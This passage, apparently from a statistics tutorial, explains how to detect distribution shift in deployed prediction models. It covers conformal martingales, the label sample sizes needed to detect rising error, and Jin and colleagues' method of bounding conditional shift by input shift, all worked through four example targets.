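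Vovk applied the tests to 9,298 handwritten digits from USPS. The capital of the test for a change in p(x|y) reached about 10 billion, and its final rise began in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The capital of the test for a change in the labels exceeded 10^18. Both results are overwhelming evidence that the distribution changed, but neither measures whether a digit classifier became less accurate.

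Conformal martingales can also monitor unlabelled data through a score such as a classifier's confidence. Earlier versions lose capital during a long period without a shift and must win it back before they can raise an alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reserves some of the capital for bets that start later, so the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. The paper also proves that no method with the same false-alarm guarantee can improve on this rate for all shift times. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal records, its method detected shifts two to five times as fast as earlier martingales. The method still detects any change in the score, harmful or not, and would miss Target B.

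The table shows which monitors would raise an alarm for each target if they had enough data. The last monitor tracks the error of the rule y = x, with a tolerance of two percentage points.

| Monitor | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the inputs | alarm | no alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Change in p(x\|y) | alarm | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Change in p(y\|x) | no alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
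| Rise in error | no alarm | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Actual error | 10% | 30% | 14% | 10% |

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning should depend on harm, because unnecessary alarms delay deployment and raise its cost. Whether a harm monitor raises an alarm depends on the chosen loss and tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, it would not raise one for Target C or Target D, even though correcting the predicted probabilities for Target D would reduce the log loss. Monitoring for a change in p(y|x) can reveal such chances to improve predictions, but the team still has to check whether the change affects any decision.

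### How many labels does it take?

Target C shows how much the choice of records to label can matter. The error of the rule y = x rises from 10% to 14%. Suppose a team already knows the source error and labels a random sample from the target. For a single one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation gives

n = [ (1.645 √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 √(0.14 × 0.86)) / 0.04 ]² ≈ 386

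Only about 39 of these 386 people are graduates, although the whole change occurs among graduates. The other 347 labels mostly add noise.

If the team knows that graduates are the group to check, it needs only eight labels. The error rate among graduates has risen from 10% to 50%. The team can label eight graduates and raise an alarm if the model is wrong about at least three of them. It would raise an alarm 3.8% of the time if the error rate were still 10%, and 85.5% of the time if it were 50%. Finding eight graduates means looking through about 80 records, but this requires no extra labels because the inputs are already available.

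Sampling only graduates would miss the problem in Target D, where graduates' error falls to about 1% while non-graduates' error rises to 50%. To cover both groups, the team could test each at the 2.5% level, using ten labels per group and raising an alarm if at least four predictions in either group are wrong. This takes 20 labels in total, still far fewer than 386. With 100 groups, the same approach takes about 19 labels per group, or 1,900 in total, so it helps most when the team can narrow down where a change is likely.

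A targeted sample also needs reweighting to estimate the overall error, which rises by only four points in Target C. A team with a tolerance of five points might decide no action is necessary, even though eight labels are enough to detect the change.

Repeated testing increases the number of labels needed. If the team checks a random sample at 40 points in time and divides the 5% error level equally among the checks, it needs about 900 labels for 80% power at any one check, instead of 386. Collecting more labels also does not shorten the wait for outcomes. If it takes three months to learn whether a borrower pays late, the first labels for loans made after a shift arrive at least three months after the shift.

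*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by combining them with labels generated by a model. The general approach is to estimate the risk from the generated labels and use the true ones to correct the estimate. The size of the reduction depends on how well the generated labels predict individual losses. In Target C, even knowing each group's exact error rate would reduce the variance of the risk estimate by only 12%, because most of the uncertainty is about which people within each group the model gets wrong.

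### Predicting conditional shift from input shift

The inputs alone cannot determine how p(y|x) has changed, but shifts in p(x) and p(y|x) might tend to occur together. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for such a pattern in two large projects that repeated social-science experiments, analysing 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used the results from one, the source, and the inputs from the other, such as age, gender and education, to predict the experimental effect at the second site.

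Correcting for the difference in inputs was not enough. Prediction intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the other site's result less often than the intended 95%. Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two shifts. Let φ be a quantity whose average is the result of interest. If the result is an average outcome, φ is simply y. Let φ_P(x) be the source average of φ at input x. The two measures are

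conditional measure = |E_Q[φ − φ_P(x)]| / sd_P(φ − φ_P(x))

input measure = √( average over inputs j of (E_Q[x_j] − E_P[x_j])² / Var_P(x_j) )

The conditional measure is the average change in the part of φ that the inputs do not explain, divided by that part's source standard deviation. The input measure is the typical change in an input's average, in units of that input's standard deviation.

Across most pairs of sites, the conditional measure was smaller than the input measure. Both measures tended to be larger between American and non-American sites than between two American sites. This pattern depended on the standardization. Earlier studies, including the one introducing DISDE, found that input shift often explains little of the difference between domains. These results are compatible, because an input that has little effect on the outcome can shift a lot without explaining much of the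 difference.

Jin and colleagues used the pattern to construct prediction intervals. They centered each interval on the source result, corrected for the target's inputs, and extended it in both directions by the input measure times the standard deviation in the first formula. These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals that allowed for the worst change within a limit on KL divergence also reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses but were much wider.

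The measures are easy to calculate for the running example, with φ = y:

| | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input measure | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Conditional measure | 0 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The pattern holds for Targets A, C and D but not for Target B. For Target C, the interval for the share of people with higher incomes is 18% plus or minus 24 points, which contains the true value of 14%. For Target B, the interval is exactly 50%, which misses the true value of 30%. The conditional measure also isn't faithful, because increases in the average label at some inputs can cancel decreases at others.

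To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues propose a model of random shift. It divides the population into many small groups of equal probability and multiplies each group's probability by an independent random factor. The groups depend on both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. The standardized averages of different characteristics then tend to shift by similar amounts, so shifts in recorded characteristics indicate the likely size of shifts in unrecorded ones. The conditional measure tends to be smaller in a randomized experiment because some of the variation in φ comes from who receives the treatment, and the model keeps the treatment probabilities fixed.

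Deployed prediction models usually involve no randomized treatment, so this reason for a smaller conditional shift may not apply. Under the random-shift model, if the recorded and unrecorded characteristics fully determine the label and there are many uncorrelated inputs, the conditional measure exceeds the input measure about 32% of the time. The input measure therefore indicates the likely size of a conditional shift but is not a reliable upper limit.

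Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings similar to these replication projects, where researchers tried to keep the studies consistent and the remaining differences had many small causes. They say the random-shift model may not apply when, for example, a study of university students is followed by one of middle-aged people. A new tax rule or a bank's decision to extend payment periods also differs from many small random changes, because it can change p(y|x) for a whole group at once while barely changing the inputs.
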